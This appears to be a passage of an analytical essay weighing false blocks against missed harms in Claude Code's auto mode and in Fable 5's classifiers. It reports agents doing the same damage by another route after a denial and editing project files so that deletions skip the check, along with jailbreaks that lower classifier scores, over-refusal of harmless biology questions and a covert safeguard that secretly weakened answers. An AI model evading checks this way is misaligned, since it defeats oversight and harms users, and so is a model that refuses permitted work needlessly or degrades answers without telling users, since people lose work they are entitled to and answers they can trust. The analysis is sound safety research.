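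The FPR and the miss rate also come from different data. Anthropic collected the overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and a classifier might be more likely to miss them too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to help decide what input the classifier should get, so the measured miss rates are probably somewhat too low.

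The FPR could be higher for customers than for Anthropic's employees. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so companies that haven't configured it to trust their own servers and storage may get more false blocks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

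Later tests give miss rates but not the matching FPRs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If real misses fell by the same five percentage points, the pipeline would catch five more harmful actions per 100,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether the FPR changed, and at an exchange rate of 1/20, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would cancel that gain.

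In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

### What a retry changes

The agent can try a safer path after a denial, so a false block does much less harm than if it ended the session. If the agent in the coding example recovers in one minute instead of two hours, the exchange rate falls from 1/20 to 1/2,400.

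At a fixed exchange rate of 1/2,400, the first stage alone has a higher net benefit than the full pipeline, about 90 per 100,000 actions compared with 83. But a fixed rate doesn't account for the average harm of a false block rising with the FPR, since retries are only a minor disruption while false blocks are rare. In a session with 200 harmless actions to screen, the full pipeline would wrongly block 0.8 of them on average, while the first stage alone would block 17. If those errors were independent, about a quarter of such sessions would stop at auto mode's limit of 20 denials when using the first stage alone.

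According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when an unattended run on Anthropic's cloud reaches the limit, it waits, possibly all night, until someone opens the session and answers a prompt.

Each denial includes an instruction not to work around the block, but the agent may still do the same damage another way on its next attempt. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens. If it happened after half of the correct blocks, the pipeline would be worthwhile only if a false block were less than about 1/10 as bad as a prevented harm.

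But some catches are worth far more than 40 hours. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes on roughly 2,000 machine instances and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

A count of denials doesn't show how many were useful. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, harmless sessions would produce the same figure if each contained about 26 screened actions.

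### Manual approval and auto mode in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

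A severity of 7 represents harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested reached at least that level in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison wasn't randomized. Anthropic had advised users to keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so the manual sessions may include more work on production systems, where the same mistake does more harm. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to do damage in each session.

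Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, 630 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 10,000 manual sessions and 26,250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. This could happen if denied actions make a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

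Auto mode also blocked far more planted dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did, so it is plausibly safer than approving prompts by habit. How much safer it is in real use remains uncertain. Anthropic could have measured the difference when it made auto mode the default in August by switching a random half of accounts first and comparing all sessions from both halves.

### The 81% miss rate

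Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a much higher miss rate. They gave an agent 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each environment contained targets the user had authorized and very similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone. In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and other jobs had almost the same name.

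The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each one with a fixed list of authorized targets, and its labels matched a human's in 44 of 50 cases.

| | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Actions that reached the classifier | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Job cancellation only | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |

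Auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions (interval 74% to 87%). Overall, it blocked harmful actions no more often than harmless ones, although it distinguished between them when the task was to cancel jobs. The false-positive count is somewhat inflated because an agent sometimes retried a wrongly blocked restart, and each attempt counted separately.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits inside the project because users can review them through version control. But the test environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual delete command, it edited the list instead. In many real systems, editing such a list wouldn't delete anything, but the missing check matters for projects whose files control live infrastructure.

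The classifier also blocked more actions when a request concerned production systems or other high-impact targets. In those cases, auto mode blocked 25% of harmful actions instead of 12%, and 35% of harmless ones instead of 9%. The lower threshold mostly added false blocks here, although lowering it is appropriate when more is at stake.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets close together. They tested one model in April 2026, before Anthropic announced its changes to the classifier. Their result is most relevant to users who give agents vague requests in systems they share with other people.

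Auto mode can be better than allowing every action even with a miss rate of 81%. In the test, where 56% of the actions were harmful, it blocked 27 harmful actions and 22 harmless ones. That is a net benefit if a false block does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a correct block prevents. If the error rates stayed the same but only one action in 1,000 was harmful, a false block would have to do less than about 1/1,040 as much harm as a correct block prevents. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with permission checks switched off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

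### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, but has more safeguards. At launch, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

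Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the classifiers would miss fewer dangerous requests, even though they would block more harmless ones. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, calls the launch "deliberately more conservative" and accepts that some legitimate science and security work could go to the weaker model.

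The margin also helps defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. Suppose a dangerous request would normally score 60%, and a jailbreak lowers its score to 20%. A threshold of 50% would miss it, but a threshold of 10% would still catch it, unless the jailbreak lowered the score further, to 1% for example. If attackers often do this, requests that score 20% are more likely to be dangerous than their scores imply, which justifies a lower threshold even if the exchange rate hasn't changed.

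Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, then restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

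Anthropic tested other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Blocking the technique therefore seems to have prevented little harm, since an attacker could get the same help from the model that answers after a switch. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile if it helped end a suspension that affected every user, but a per-request calculation wouldn't include that benefit.

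### Complaints from users and researchers

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that just after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. ilSoftware.it reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard oncology terms, and contrasts users' experience with Anthropic's figure of 5%. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

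These complaints are compatible with the published 5% figure because it is an average over all sessions. Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology and 90% of those switch models, while 3% of other sessions do. The average would be 4.7%, but a biologist would find Fable 5 almost unusable for work.

The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard, which secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that it would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who heads a nonprofit research group, objected that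 Anthropic was denying others a use of the model that it kept for itself.

Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and agreed to make these interventions visible. In an explanation from its developer account, quoted by Simon Willison, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, so it could release one quickly with very few false flags.

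Anthropic had therefore accepted more harm per false flag in exchange for fewer false flags. A user who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it, has no reason to try another model, and can't report the mistake. If a hidden false flag does ten times as much harm as a visible one, and both safeguards catch the same requests, the hidden safeguard is better only if it raises fewer than a tenth as many false flags. The secrecy also affects users who are never flagged, because they can't tell whether their answers are the model's best.

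### The August revision

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in early August, when the model had been available to the public for about 40 days, not counting the suspension. The company rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In its testing, the change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

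The 85% figure gives a rough idea of the original filter's precision. If the new filter still catches everything Anthropic wants to restrict, at most 15 of every 100 earlier switches involved restricted content, and the rest were false flags. Far fewer can have stopped someone with harmful intentions, because the restricted topics include ordinary drug research.

However, a filter that randomly ignored 85% of the requests it used to flag would also cut switches by 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate for either version. Without those two rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a higher threshold.

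### Figures that net benefit would need

| Quantity | What Anthropic has published about Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | Less than 5% of sessions at launch, for all topics together |
| FPR | No figure |
| TPR | Over 99% for one reported cyber technique, with no figure for real misuse |
| Base rate | No figure |
| Harm of a false flag | No estimate of how much worse the weaker model's answers are |
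| Benefit of a true flag | No estimate of how often a switch prevents harm |

The share of sessions that trigger a switch can't replace the false positive rate, because it includes correct flags and is the same whether a session has one switch or ten.

The harm of a false flag also depends on how a customer accesses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model automatically answers blocked requests. Companies that connect their software to Fable 5 have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer.

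Some false flags also cost money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for the tokens in most blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge applies to biology, copying attempts and the development of advanced language models. Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't publish those rates.

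### Was the broad filter justified?

Anthropic mainly argues that a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 lost very little, because that was the most capable Claude model available to the public before the launch. People working on other subjects gained a better model. The false flags seem like a large loss only in comparison with an unfiltered Fable 5, which Anthropic wasn't willing to release.

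The possible harm was also serious. Anthropic judged in its safety assessment that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it didn't think the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The cyber filter seems to have worked well against people who weren't trying to evade it, since Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Testers in a public bounty programme found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of requests in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

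An invented example shows how many false flags such stakes might justify. Suppose 50,000 of every million sessions trigger a switch, one of the million is dangerous, and the filter catches it. If each false flag wastes one minute, they waste about 830 hours in total. If one such catch in 10,000 prevents a catastrophe, the filter is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe is worse than 8.3 million lost hours, or about 4,000 years of full-time work. A pandemic would be far worse than that. But as with other catastrophic harms, the filter could stop being worthwhile if the chance of prevention were much lower.

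Professional researchers may also lose far more than one minute per switch. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of the company's own drug-design work about tenfold, and acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. If just 1% of the 50,000 switches each set a researcher back 40 hours, the filter would waste about 20,000 hours per million sessions instead of 830. Some of that work might have led to treatments, so the harm would extend beyond the researchers.

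A low threshold doesn't justify every false flag. The chance that someone asking "What is protein?" is building a weapon is so small that almost no exchange rate between missed threats and false flags would justify blocking the question. A flag like that more likely reflects an imprecise classifier than a considered judgment about risk. Anthropic later removed most of the biology switches and says it gave up little protection by doing so, which suggests that most of them probably did little good.

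On the available evidence, the broad filter looks reasonable as a temporary alternative to delay, if it caught most of the dangerous requests. It would be harder to defend as a permanent policy, because the alternative would then be a narrower filter rather than a delay. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

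Another option is to treat users differently depending on how trustworthy they are. Anthropic now gives verified life-science organizations access to its most capable models for internal research, and it considers signals of an account's trustworthiness when refining the safeguards on its Opus models. A virology question from a verified vaccine laboratory is less likely to be dangerous than the same question from an unknown account, so the same threshold probability would let more of the laboratory's requests through. The verification has to be reliable, because an attacker who took over a trusted account would face a weaker filter.
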